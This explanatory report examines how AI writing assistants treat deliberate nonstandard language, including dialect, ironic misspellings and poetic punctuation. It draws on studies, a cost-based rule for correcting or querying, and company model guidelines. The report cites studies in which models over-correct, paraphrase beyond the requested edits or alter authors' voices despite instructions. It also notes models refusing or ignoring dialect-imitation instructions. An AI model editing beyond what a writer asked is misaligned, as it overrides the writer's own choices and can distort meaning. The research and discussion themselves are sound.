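In a 2011 study of Twitter, Brody and Diakopoulos found that lengthened words, such as "soooo", were strongly associated with opinion and emotion. Changing "soooo tired" to "so tired" keeps the literal meaning but makes the writer sound less tired. That matters less than losing the joke in "profeshunal", but it could still matter in a message to a friend or in a novel's dialogue.

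It is less clear how well current models recognise these forms. *SarcasmBench* (2024) tested 11 language models on six standard collections of sarcastic and sincere texts. GPT-4 did best of these, but smaller models trained specifically to detect sarcasm outperformed it. Those language models are now old, and labelling a text as sarcastic is a different task from recognising that one misspelling conveys the sarcasm.

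A current assistant could probably explain "Very profeshunal" if asked. But, as with habitual "be", a model can recognise a form and still not use it. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that counts how many ironic and how many accidental misspellings an assistant corrects when it proofreads a text containing both.

### Emily Dickinson's punctuation

Literary style is harder still, because a writer may use punctuation in a way that no one else does. In 1866, for example, the newspaper the *Springfield Republican* printed Emily Dickinson's poem about a snake, "A narrow Fellow in the Grass", without her consent. Dickinson had let the third line, "You may have met Him – did you not", run on into the fourth, which describes how suddenly the snake appears. The newspaper put a punctuation mark between the two lines.

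In a letter to the critic Thomas Wentworth Higginson, Dickinson complained about a punctuation mark added between two lines of her poem, explaining that "the third and fourth were one". An editor could reasonably have thought the mark was missing by accident, but we know from the letter that she wanted the line left open.

After Emily Dickinson's death, Thomas Wentworth Higginson and Mabel Loomis Todd published a selection of her poems in 1890. They replaced many of her dashes with conventional punctuation, removed many of her capitals, added titles and changed some words. Most readers didn't see the poems with her own punctuation until Thomas H. Johnson's edition of 1955. Johnson could work from the surviving manuscripts, but someone who pastes a poem into a chat assistant and keeps only the edited version may have no original to return to.

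Today's models have different habits from Victorian editors. The ones van Nuenen tested tended to add dashes, so they might well keep Dickinson's and add some to the work of a poet who avoided them. Apparently no one has tested this directly either, by having a model proofread poems or fiction and asking the writers which changes they would reject. Such a test would need unpublished work, because a model trained on many copies of Dickinson's poems could reproduce her punctuation from memory.

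## What do people who write in dialect want from an assistant?

People who write in African American English (AAE) mostly want to decide when software changes their wording. In the few studies on this, they resented corrections to words they had used on purpose, but many valued help with writing Standard American English (SAE) for work. They disagreed more about whether an assistant should write in AAE.

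### Corrections that alienate and corrections that help

For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans about autocorrect, grammar checkers and ChatGPT, and watched them write. Each participant spent three minutes in Google Docs typing a piece of gossip as if texting a best friend, then discussed the words Google Docs had flagged. Next, they read ChatGPT's continuation of their story. A researcher had told ChatGPT to keep the participant's tone and vernacular.

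Most of the complaints were about slang, dialect and names. One woman expected that if she typed "fleek", from the phrase "on fleek" (perfect), the software would ask whether she meant "flake", and she concluded that "it wasn't built for us". Some had seen their own names underlined in red. A graduate student said she hated the red line and that it made her self-conscious about using a word even when she knew her spelling was right.

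These interviews suggest that even an underline, which only marks a word as a possible error, can hurt people. The red line looks the same under a person's name as under a typo, which may be why the people interviewed took it as a judgement.

Yet many of the same people valued these tools when they needed to sound professional. One woman thought a text generator could help applicants get past the software that screens job applications. Her parents, who learned English as a second language, dictate messages to business vendors and use the underlines to spot words the phone has misheard. Another woman said she used Grammarly to sound "a little bit more intelligent", and added that the result sounds "like a Caucasian person".

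The study can't show how common these views are. All but one of the 13 participants were under 35, ten had at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers recruited mainly through the lead author's social media and group chats. People with strong feelings may also have been more likely to volunteer. A text to a best friend is also the kind of writing people are least likely to want corrected.

### When people want an assistant to use AAE

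In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) report a larger survey of 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE. It covered different situations, including a customer-service chatbot, a work assistant, an avatar that teaches a course, and software that completes the user's own emails and text messages. For each, people could choose SAE always, AAE always, automatic matching of the user's variety, a setting that the user controls, or no preference.

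Overall, Standard American English (SAE) and the user-controlled setting were the most popular answers. People leaned towards SAE for email and were more willing to accept automatic matching in text messages. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that Black Americans generally want SAE as the default in formal contexts and the freedom to switch to African American English (AAE).

Most of these questions were about the assistant's own voice, so the answers are weak evidence about editing. Someone who wants a customer-service chatbot to reply in SAE may still object if an assistant changes "He be working late" in her memoir. The questions about autocomplete are the most relevant, because autocomplete finishes the user's own sentence. Wu and colleagues found that language models tend to continue AAE in SAE, so without a setting or automatic matching, a text message could switch dialect halfway through.

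### Keeping a dialect and imitating it

People can want an assistant to keep the dialect they wrote without wanting it to write new dialect for them. Keeping "He be working late" only requires copying four words, but writing a new sentence for Mama requires working out what an AAE speaker would say in her place.

When participants in Basoah and colleagues' study read ChatGPT's continuations, one gave its imitation of African American English (AAE) an "A for effort". Another called it "almost disrespectful" and compared it to the dialogue in 1970s films with Black characters. She still wanted software to understand AAE, and thought her phone could at least "just let me type how I type". Two others thought writing tools should be able to converse in AAE.

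Short imitations can be convincing, though. Sandoval and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral the beginnings of real interview answers and tweets in AAE and asked them to write the endings. The prompts included two to five other examples of AAE, because without examples the models often refused or ignored the instruction. Another group of 228 Black Americans rated the endings without knowing which ones people had written.

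On a scale from −2 to 2, the raters gave GPT-4o mini's tweet endings an average of 0.99 for containing features of AAE and the real endings −0.57. They mostly disagreed that the models' endings were mocking or offensive, although they were close to neutral about Llama's. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as the human text.

But an imitation with more noticeable AAE than the original may be exaggerated, and Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers could find it excessive. One rater strongly agreed that a Mixtral ending, which spelled "was" as "wuz" and "that" as "dat" throughout, was mocking.

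Dunlap and McCoy compared how often particular features appear in about 110,000 tweets that probably contained AAE and in tweets that three models wrote when asked for AAE. The table shows how many sentences in every 10,000 contained each feature.

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Missing copula | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
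| Negative concord | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| "Done", as in "I done lost my wallet" | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

Each model got something badly wrong, but the mistakes differed. Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did and habitual "be" only a tenth as often, while GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people did, so an instruction to use more AAE, or less, wouldn't fix this. The models also used features in different places than people did. By Dunlap and McCoy's count, none of the models used habitual "be" after "he" or "she", although people did.

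The counts came from a program whose reported accuracy of 99% for habitual "be" may mean little. The feature occurs in fewer than one sentence in 200, so a program that never detected it could be just as accurate. "Ain't" is much easier to count, so we can be more certain that Llama overuses it.

Dunlap and McCoy also had the models write imitation interviews, in which all three used habitual "be" less than half as often as real speakers. However, the prompt asked for an African American speaker without mentioning AAE, so the models may have defaulted to SAE. The researchers read 30 of these interviews closely and often found stories of single-parent homes, gangs and escape through basketball. An assistant that imitates a group's speech may therefore also bring in stereotypes about its members' lives.

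These results are compatible with the favourable ratings. A reader can't tell from one short passage that a model overuses "ain't", but someone who used the assistant every day might notice. All these models are now old, and newer ones may imitate AAE better.

When an assistant has to add words, it can't keep a dialect without imitating it. If a novelist asks for a longer version of Mama's speech, the assistant must write the new lines in either African American English or Standard American English.

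### The case for normalizing

The main argument for changing dialect to SAE is that readers may penalise the writer for using dialect. There is good evidence that listeners penalise speakers for it. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which people who heard a Black speaker give an alibi found the speaker less trustworthy and more criminal when the alibi was in AAE. Other research it reviews found that landlords in mainly white areas were less likely to offer appointments to callers who sounded Black, and that AAE speakers earned less than their SAE-speaking peers.

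Hofmann and colleagues tested language models for this prejudice. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in AAE or SAE that never mentioned race, and measured which adjectives each model was most likely to use for the writer. One pair of texts began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

The five adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, its top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Training on human feedback apparently improved what the models said about race without removing the prejudice against dialect. In hypothetical decisions, the models also gave AAE speakers less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often.

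Texts with more features of African American English (AAE) drew stronger stereotypes from the models, so changing even some of those features to standard English might have helped a writer being judged by one of them. But these models are now several generations old.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used a similar method on ten open-weight models. They presented 260 statements in several varieties of English as coming from a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective they calculated:

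q = score(adjective | AAE) − score(adjective | SAE)

Each score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for the adjective's length. A positive q means the model associates the adjective more strongly with AAE. For negative adjectives, q averaged 0.154, so they were roughly 17% more probable after AAE. The effect was small (Cohen's d = 0.18) but fairly consistent, and all ten models associated AAE with more negative adjectives when describing a roommate.

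Some of the shift may have nothing to do with prejudice. Abdullah and Orji compared a person who likes red with one who likes blue, and dialect moved the scores only modestly more than color preference did. In the roommate setting, AAE made both "dirty" and "clean" more probable. The experiment measured word probabilities, so we don't know whether any of these models would have rejected a tenant.

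Kondapally and Smerdon (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found more dialect bias when models judged AAE and SAE tweets together than when they judged them separately. This could affect job applicants if an employer's software ranks applications against one another. Further training reduced the bias for some traits when models saw one tweet at a time, but did so less reliably when they compared tweets side by side.

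Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues found no clear penalty for AAE in the marking of school mathematics. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, they had GPT-4o mark 394 pupils' answers from 0 to 4. Each answer contained a feature of AAE, such as negative concord or habitual "be", and the researchers wrote a second version with that feature changed to SAE. The originals averaged 1.36 and the changed versions 1.39, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But many of the changed answers still contained other AAE features or misspellings, so the experiment can't show how GPT-4o would have marked fully standard answers.

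The researchers then told GPT-4o not to mark pupils down for AAE. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the changed ones. But the new prompt also no longer required a complete explanation for full marks, which could account for the increase.

Normalizing can easily go wrong, even when a person does it. One pupil wrote "no one can't pay no more than 12$", which in AAE means nobody can pay more than $12. The researchers' SAE version, "any one can pay more than 12$", means the opposite.

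Essays may be riskier for pupils who write in AAE, because markers judge the language as well as the content. In earlier experiments that Siedahmed and colleagues review, human markers penalised AAE grammar more heavily than bad writing, and GPT-4 was only slightly less biased.

The evidence of prejudice is therefore strongest for human listeners and less consistent for machines. This evidence gives writers a good reason to want an SAE version of a job application, but not of everything they write. It also doesn't justify correcting dialect without telling the writer, who usually knows more than the assistant about who will read the text and what would be lost by changing it.

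### The dispute among writing teachers

Writing teachers in the United States have argued about this trade-off for decades. In 1974, the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an association of college writing teachers, affirmed "the students' right to their own patterns and varieties of language". It included "the dialects of their nurture" in that right and called for teachers to be trained to respect those dialects.

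Antonio Byrd, who teaches English at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, applies that principle to chat assistants. In *Practicing a Linguistic Justice Mindset with Large Language Models*, he argues that SAE appeals to students because it makes them feel they belong in higher education, and that assistants that produce it by default make it harder for teachers to affirm the dialects students bring with them.

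Byrd shows what normalizing can lose, using an AI translation of dialogue from Zora Neale Hurston's novel *Their Eyes Were Watching God*. A character says of another woman, "She sits high, but she looks low." The AI rendered this in SAE as "She acts as if she's important, but in reality, she's not." It also changed the narrator's "drawled through her nose" to "said in a drawn-out manner", although the original was already SAE.

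Other people care more about access to jobs and education. When Oakland's school board recognised Ebonics, Byrd recalls, many Black celebrities feared that pupils would learn it instead of SAE. The comedian Bill Cosby mocked the decision in *The Wall Street Journal* by imagining a teenager whose "Lemme ax you" frightens a traffic officer. The joke is unfair to the board, which aimed to teach pupils SAE. But the celebrities' worry is reasonable, because a school that doesn't teach SAE puts its pupils at a disadvantage if employers and officials judge people by their speech.

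Byrd replies that speaking "proper English" doesn't protect Black drivers from the police. More generally, teaching people to change their speech to avoid prejudice leaves the prejudice in place. Someone on the other side could accept this and still point out that a pupil applying for a job next month can't wait for employers to change.

The two positions are closer than the argument over Oakland suggests. Byrd sees nothing wrong with having a standard and doesn't want teachers to stop teaching it, but he objects to using it as the only measure of a student's intellectual ability. He encourages students to use assistants for drafting and copy-editing, but advises them not to leave their linguistic style to the software. When he tried to get assistants to write in various dialects, some of the results were caricatures.

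### What should happen when the writer hasn't chosen?

Both sides can therefore support an assistant that lets the writer choose. Teachers who want students to master SAE need a tool that can show the standard form, but they have no reason to want every poem or text message written in it. Teachers who defend students' dialects object to software that imposes SAE, but a student who asks for SAE is exercising the same right to choose as one who keeps a dialect.

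They still differ over the default. Suppose someone pastes in "We was broke by then" and writes only "proofread this". If access matters most, there is a good case for changing it to "We were". People who don't know that a form will count against them can't ask for help with it, but someone who uses AAE deliberately can tell the assistant to leave it alone.

People who put the right to one's own language first would make the opposite choice. If the default is SAE, AAE speakers have to ask to keep their own grammar, while SAE speakers don't. The assistant also treats AAE as a mistake whenever the writer forgets to ask. Some of the people Basoah and colleagues interviewed were already tired of undoing corrections, and one worried that children would come to think there was only one way to speak.

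Asking the writer avoids imposing either choice, but outside pressure may influence her answer. Byrd describes a study by April Baker-Bell in which Black high-school students read samples of Black English and mainstream English and imagined the speakers. One student pictured the first speaker as a "thug" with little education, while the students generally imagined the second as a college graduate with a house and a family. A writer with those associations might accept a change to "We were" out of shame. She might also want the change because she knows how her readers will react, and an assistant can't tell from her answer which reason she has.

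Even the names of a tool's options can favour one dialect. A woman in Basoah and colleagues' study suggested that writing tools could have a "writer's mode" and an "academic mode", but then withdrew the idea because calling SAE the academic mode would still exclude AAE from academic writing.

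## When should an assistant keep, query or correct a departure?

When a writer hasn't said what to keep, an assistant should correct departures that are almost certainly errors, leave those that are almost certainly deliberate, and ask about the rest. Simple arithmetic shows how certain it needs to be. It also shows that people who disagree about the default for dialect, as writing teachers do, can still agree about when to ask.

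### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a departure is an error, meaning that the writer would want it fixed. Unlike autocorrect's noisy-channel estimate, p allows for writers who meant what they typed. The rule needs three more numbers:

- B is the benefit of fixing an error.
- C is the cost of changing a deliberate departure.
- f is the cost of a query, which is mostly the writer's time and attention.

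Leaving the departure alone counts as zero, because the writer gets their own words back. A correction gains B if the departure was an error and loses C if it was deliberate, so on average:

value of correcting = pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero only if p > C/(B + C), so an assistant that can't ask questions should correct a departure only when p is above that threshold.

If changing a deliberate departure does four times as much harm as fixing an error does good (B = 1, C = 4), the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. An assistant that is 70% sure a departure is an error should then leave it alone, because ten such corrections would on average fix seven errors and spoil three deliberate choices, for a net effect of 7 − 12 = −5.

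If the assistant can ask, and the writer answers accurately, the errors get fixed and the deliberate departures survive:

value of querying = pB − f

Asking is better than leaving the departure alone when p > f/B, and better than correcting it when the harm that asking prevents, (1 − p)C, exceeds f, which means p < 1 − f/C. With f = 0.1, B = 1 and C = 4, the assistant should leave the departure alone when p is below 0.1, ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.975, and correct it when p is above 0.975.

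So when a query is little burden, the assistant should ask in most of the cases it would otherwise have corrected and in many it would have left alone. As the burden grows, the range of cases where it should ask narrows. In this example the range disappears when f reaches 0.8, and the assistant again chooses only between leaving and correcting.

### The six departures in the shop-sign passage

The table applies these numbers to the passage about Mama and the shop sign, which came with the request "proofread this". The probabilities are invented for illustration.

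| Departure | p | Value of correcting | Value of querying | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 | Correct |
| We was | 0.50 | −1.50 | 0.40 | Query |
| REFUNS | 0.05 | −3.75 | −0.05 | Leave |
| profeshunal | 0.03 | −3.85 | −0.07 | Leave |
| He be working late | 0.02 | −3.90 | −0.08 | Leave |
| don't nobody wait up | 0.02 | −3.90 | −0.08 | Leave |

The assistant would change only "new" to "knew", mention that change, and ask whether the writer wants to keep "We was". An assistant that couldn't ask would also leave "We was" unchanged, since 0.5 is below 0.8.

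The estimate for "We was" can be very rough, because any value between 0.1 and 0.975 leads to a query. The estimate for "new" has to be more exact. It is just under 1, because a novelist might write "new" for "knew" to show that the narrator can't spell, but nothing else in the narration suggests this.

### Evidence about what the writer meant

An assistant can update p by converting it to odds, p / (1 − p). For each clue, it multiplies the odds by the clue's probability if the departure was an error, divided by the clue's probability if the departure was deliberate.

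For "We was", the odds of a mistake start at 1 to 1. Suppose the narrator writes "they was" on the next page, and that this is five times as likely if "We was" is deliberate. The odds fall to 1 to 5, so p is about 0.17 and the assistant should still ask. If the writer also kept "ain't" when the assistant queried it in an earlier chapter, and that clue is equally strong, the odds fall to 1 to 25. Then p is about 0.04 and the assistant should leave "We was" alone. Multiplying like this works only for independent clues, and ten more examples of "they was" would mostly repeat the evidence from the first.

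The wording of the request matters most because it can change what counts as an error. "Make this suitable for a job application" suggests that the writer wants Standard English, even where the dialect is grammatical. "Fix the spelling" doesn't cover "We was", so the assistant shouldn't change it, however high p is, though it could mention it.

A nonstandard form inside quotation marks is less likely to be an error, and wrongly changing it does more harm because the assistant would be altering someone else's words. Quotation marks are weaker evidence against typing mistakes. If Mama's speech contained "teh", the writer probably mistyped it.

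An assistant can use genre to make a first estimate of whether a departure is deliberate, since nonstandard grammar is more likely to be intended in a memoir, a song or a text message than in a laboratory report. But memoirists make typing mistakes too, so genre is little help in judging a form like "new".

Consistency helps separate slips from habits, but it is better evidence about grammar than about spelling. A writer who types "new" for "knew" once and "knew" everywhere else has almost certainly slipped. Someone who always writes "definately" probably still wants it corrected. Switching between forms isn't always a slip, since people who write in dialect often do it.

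An assistant that knows a dialect's rules can tell dialect from mistakes better than one that only notices nonstandard grammar. "He be working late" follows the AAE rule for habitual "be". "I your puppet" breaks the rule for leaving out the copula, because AAE speakers keep "am", so it is more likely to be a typing mistake. But a form that fits the rules, such as "She at work", can still be a mistake.

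The writer's earlier choices are usually the best evidence of what they want, especially if they saw a correction and rejected it. The assistant should apply those choices narrowly, since keeping "profeshunal" as a joke in one text doesn't mean the writer wants it in a later cover letter.

### When the stakes change

Setting C = 4 means assuming that preserving a deliberate choice matters more than fixing an error. One reason is that the writer can still find a missed error, while a silent correction hides the original wording. But someone who worries mainly about access to jobs might reverse the values to B = 4 and C = 1. Without queries, the threshold for correcting would then fall from 0.8 to 0.2, so the assistant would change "We was" to "We were".

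If the assistant can query the user, it should ask between 0.025 and 0.9 under this second set of values, and between 0.1 and 0.975 under the original set. Both ranges include 0.5, so the two sides of the argument about dialect would agree that the assistant should ask at that value, though they would give opposite instructions to an assistant that can't ask.

In legal text, C can be much higher. If a witness says "I didn't take nothing", a clumsy correction could turn a denial into a confession. With C = 20 and the other values unchanged, the assistant should query anything between 0.1 and 0.995, including "new". Publication can also raise B, because a printed mistake is embarrassing and hard to withdraw. With B = 4, querying is worthwhile above 0.025, so the assistant should also ask about "REFUNS" and "profeshunal". A human copy-editor might likewise ask the author to check the sign's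 wording before the book is printed.

Showing a correction lowers C, because the writer can undo it. If having to notice and reverse a wrong change puts C at only 0.5, an assistant that can't ask should correct when the probability of a mistake is above 0.33. This assumes the writer reviews the changes. Someone who accepts 300 tracked changes without reading them is no better protected than if the assistant had made them silently.

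### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI says that models translating, annotating or reformatting a text "should not change any aspects of the text" beyond what the user or developer requested. In a chat, the model may tell the user that other changes are warranted.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks a model to add type annotations, which label the kinds of data a program handles, to a program that finds the smallest number in a list. A bug makes the program return zero whenever all the numbers are positive. In a chat, the model should add the annotations, leave the bug in place and point it out. If a developer has asked for the code alone, the model should leave the bug without comment, and fixing it counts as a violation.

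An assistant that treated "We was" the same way would leave it and mention it. But proofreading differs from adding annotations, because the user has asked for corrections without specifying which ones. When a request is unclear, OpenAI tells models to consider the context and any available user history, give "a robust answer or a safe guess", and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It tells them to go ahead despite some ambiguity when another program will use the output directly. A proofreading tool that sends its output straight to another program would need the threshold for assistants that can't ask.

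OpenAI also wants models to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. With dialect, this could lead an assistant to favour what the majority prefers. Even if most people who type "We was" want "We were", that is only a starting estimate that clues in the text should be able to override.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The entries mainly describe changes concerning teenagers, false premises and models' limits, along with unspecified small changes. Neither entry mentions how much a model should change when editing a user's text.

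*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic generally prefers broad principles to specific rules, because a model can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. It accepts that rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and keeps some for especially high-stakes cases. Proofreading rarely has such high stakes, so Claude would mostly have to judge whether to change "We was". This lets Claude adapt to unusual texts, such as a Dickinson poem, but makes it harder for a writer to predict what Claude will do.

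These documents state what the companies want, but their models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests of how well they follow it. In the editing experiments, GPT-4o-mini went well beyond corrections when asked to fix a learner's errors. Two months after Anthropic published the constitution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the style of personal stories considerably even when told to preserve the author's voice.

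### How often to ask, and how

Queries become more burdensome as they accumulate. If f has risen from 0.1 to 0.3 by the twentieth question, the assistant should query only between 0.3 and 0.925.

An assistant can interrupt the writer less by asking about a pattern once. If "We was" occurs 40 times in a memoir, one answer can settle every instance. Because that one question could fix 40 errors, it is worth asking even if the chance that the pattern is a mistake is well below 0.1. The assistant should put the question in a note after the edited text, so that the writer can see the rest of the work before answering.

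Too many queries can also make the answers less reliable. OpenAI warns that repeated requests for approval of trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". OpenAI gives this as a reason for a policy and cites no experiment. But the risk matters because the decision rule has so far assumed that writers always answer accurately.

To allow for wrong answers, let e be the probability that a writer who meant a form gives it up when asked. They might do so out of habit, or because the question made the form sound like a mistake. Asking is then better than leaving the form alone only if

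p > (f + eC) / (B + eC)

With the original costs and e = 0.1, this threshold rises from 0.1 to about 0.36. With e = 0.25 it is 0.55, so the assistant should leave "We was" alone instead of asking. If the writer accepts every suggestion, e is 1, and a query has the same result as a correction but takes an extra click.

The query "Did you mean 'We were'?" implies that the writer made a mistake. A better version is "I left 'We was' as the narrator's voice. Would you prefer 'We were'?" This keeps the writer's words unless they decide otherwise, and it gives the standard form to someone who doesn't know it.

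Research on ableist language suggests that explaining a query can help the writer decide how to respond. Wording that demeans disabled people is usually Standard English, but it presents a similar problem for a writing tool because the writer may not see anything wrong with it. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), 110 disabled people read short stories written by GPT-4o, identified ableist phrases, explained the problem in two or three sentences and suggested a replacement. More than 100 other disabled people then compared these notes with GPT-4o's. They agreed with both equally but preferred the AI's, citing its consistency and accessible style, though they also valued the emotional depth of the human notes.

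The participants judged notes on stories they hadn't written, so the study doesn't show how writers react to notes on their own work. In one story, a blind woman smells freshly brewed coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". Only 33% of participants in the second part of the study considered that sentence ableist. A note calling it ableist could be clear and fluent but still mislead, because it would present a minority view as settled fact. Similarly, a note on "We was" should explain that the form is regular in some dialects and that some readers will take it for a mistake.

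Smith and colleagues also point out that some remarks are hard to correct without losing what the speaker meant. Their example is "It's so inspiring that you can make your own coffee", which the speaker intends as a compliment. If an assistant can't find a standard version that keeps the meaning, it should describe its concern and leave the rewording to the writer.

Getting a writer's permission for each change doesn't fully protect their sense of authorship. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested an editor that suggested one sentence at a time, only on request, and let the writer decide whether to accept it. Each of 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach called "Emma". On a seven-point scale, they rated their ownership of the proposal about 1.0 point lower than their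 ownership of the email, and the cover letter about 0.85 points lower.

Some of that difference may come from the documents, since everyone wrote the email without AI and the other two with it. The suggestions also added new sentences, which probably affects ownership more than changing one verb. Comparing participants is more informative. Half of them got suggestions based on a sample of their earlier writing, and their sense of ownership was about 0.43 points higher than the others'. They also used more of the AI's text. A replacement that sounds like the writer may therefore feel less intrusive, but the writer may also accept it more readily, so it matters more that the assistant has understood what they meant.

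### Guessing who the writer is

Using dialect as evidence could lead an assistant to guess a writer's race. Such guesses will often be wrong, because many African Americans don't use AAE and some other people do. An assistant that relied on these guesses might preserve a Black writer's typing mistake in "She at work" and correct the same words from a white writer who grew up with the dialect. Language models have also associated AAE with negative traits, so a guess about identity could affect the rest of the assistant's advice.

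To apply the decision rule, the assistant only needs to make an estimate about the words. It can check whether a form follows a dialect's grammar and fits the surrounding text without considering the writer's name or photograph. If it queries "We was", it should ask whether to keep the phrase, not whether the writer speaks AAE. If it remembers the answer, it should store a preference for that form without labelling the person. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a list of someone's preferred dialect forms can still suggest their background.

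### Writers who don't know the standard form

The argument about access to jobs and education is a stronger objection to preserving departures by default. A learner of English who writes "discuss about" may not know that many readers consider it wrong. If the assistant leaves it without comment, the writer doesn't get the chance to decide whether to keep it.

But not knowing the standard form doesn't make a departure deliberate. If the learner would want "discuss about" fixed, it is an error, and a request for help with English grammar makes that much more likely. Fixing it also helps more when the writer would otherwise repeat it, so the assistant should be readier to ask. OpenAI tells models to assume by default that users want to learn, which would support a brief explanation. The objection is therefore a good reason to raise doubtful forms with the writer, but a weak reason to correct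 them silently.

Some learners won't be able to answer "Is this deliberate?" because they don't know the alternatives. If a learner writes "discuss about", the assistant can help more by explaining that the phrase is common in Indian English but that Standard British and American English omit "about", and then asking which readers the learner is writing for.

### Users who ask for formal prose

If a user asks for formal Standard English, an assistant that keeps querying dialect forms is ignoring the request. In the shop-sign passage, such a request might raise p for "We was" from 0.5 to 0.98, just above the threshold for correcting it. The assistant should then change "We was" to "We were" without lecturing the user about dialect.

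Mama's words and the shop sign are still quotations, though, and people often quote informal speech in formal prose. The assistant should leave them alone unless the user asks to standardise them too. "Very profeshunal" may be too informal for the new version, but correcting the spelling would ruin the joke, so the assistant should ask whether to keep it or cut it.

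## How can the preservation of intended language be measured?

To measure whether an assistant preserves intended language, researchers need to know which nonstandard forms the writer would keep. The usual scores for grammar correction don't account for this because they compare the assistant's edits with someone else's corrections. Using a different set of corrections can also reverse the ranking of two assistants. Reporting both the share of errors fixed and the share of deliberate nonstandard forms kept would be more informative, but there doesn't seem to be a published test set with the labels this requires.

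### Precision, recall and F0.5

Scoring starts with a reference, a version of the text that a teacher or other expert has corrected. A program compares the original with the assistant's version and lists the edits, then does the same for the reference. An edit counts as correct if it is on both lists.

*The MultiGEC-2025 Shared Task on Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction at NLP4CALL* (Masciolini, Caines and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a learner's letter to a friend who is ill. The reference correction makes four edits: it adds a comma, cuts "the" from "in the bed", changes "wish" to "hope" and inserts "be" in "you will well soon". A hypothetical system cuts "the" and inserts "be", but misses the other two edits and adds an unnecessary "some" before "relief".

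Precision (P) is the share of the system's edits that match the reference, here 2/3. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's edits that the system made, here 2/4. The usual way to combine them is

F0.5 = (1.25 × P × R) ÷ (0.25 × P + R)

which gives 0.625 in this case (the paper prints a much lower figure by mistake). F0.5 gives precision more weight, on the reasoning that wrong corrections do learners more harm than missed ones. A system that makes only correct edits but finds half the errors scores 0.83. One that finds every error, but makes an equal number of unnecessary edits, scores 0.56.

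F0.5 can expose over-correction. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to fix the grammar and spelling in learners' sentences. Precision was often below 45%. When the researchers told the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase, F0.5 rose by 1 to 11 points out of 100 for six of the seven, but recall fell by 6 to 22 points. So newer models also over-correct, as older ones such as GPT-4o-mini do, and telling models to make minimal edits causes them to miss more errors.

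Low precision can exaggerate the problem, though, because a good correction counts as wrong if the reference fixed the sentence differently.

### Minimal and fluent references

A reference can contain only minimal edits or also include fluency edits. In a blog post for Grammarly, Napoles and Yin give the example "social media has shorten our distance". The minimal correction is "has shortened our distance", and the fluent one is "has shortened the distance between us".

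Napoles and Yin argue that reference corrections should be fluent, because a grammatical sentence can still be one that no native speaker would say. They describe a collection of about 1,500 sentences by learners, each of which four people corrected to sound natural. But they also found that the most fluent of four correction systems changed the meaning of 15 sentences in a sample of 100. It turned a clumsy sentence about an advertisement prompting an unplanned purchase into "First, please let me buy something bad."

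*JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, counts an edit as valid only if the new sentence reads more smoothly, is grammatical, and keeps or clarifies the meaning. Its dataset has 2,797 pairs of sentences that differ by a single edit, of which 1,459 are valid. For example, changing "a day habit" to "an everyday habit" is valid even though the reference correction is "a daily habit".

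This addresses a weakness of references, since Zhan and colleagues cite research that found even short sentences have more than 1,000 valid corrections on average. An ordinary correction can also pass the fluency test because fixing an error makes a sentence smoother, but so can an edit to a sentence that had nothing wrong with it. Changing "We was" to "We were" would probably pass all three tests for a reader of Standard English, even if the writer chose "We was" deliberately. Experts in teaching, proofreading or linguistics judged many of the pairs, but the researchers accepted 835, or 57% of the valid pairs, without a new check because they came from fluent references.

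People who compare corrections often prefer fluent ones, which affects how researchers choose a scoring method. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction*, checked whether automatic scores agreed with human rankings of 12 systems. Scores from ERRANT, a standard program for comparing edits, had a correlation of 0.70 with the human judgments. When the researchers added two sets of fluent corrections written by people, the correlation fell to −0.50. This figure exaggerates the reversal, because two unusual entries can dominate this kind of correlation. The rank correlation fell only to 0.05, but at that level ERRANT's scores still no longer predicted what people preferred.

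When told to focus on fluency, GPT-4 kept a correlation above 0.97 with the same human judgments. But the people doing the ranking hadn't written the sentences, so their preference for fluent text doesn't show that the writers would have wanted it. The high correlation is therefore not enough reason for a developer to choose GPT-4 as the better judge.

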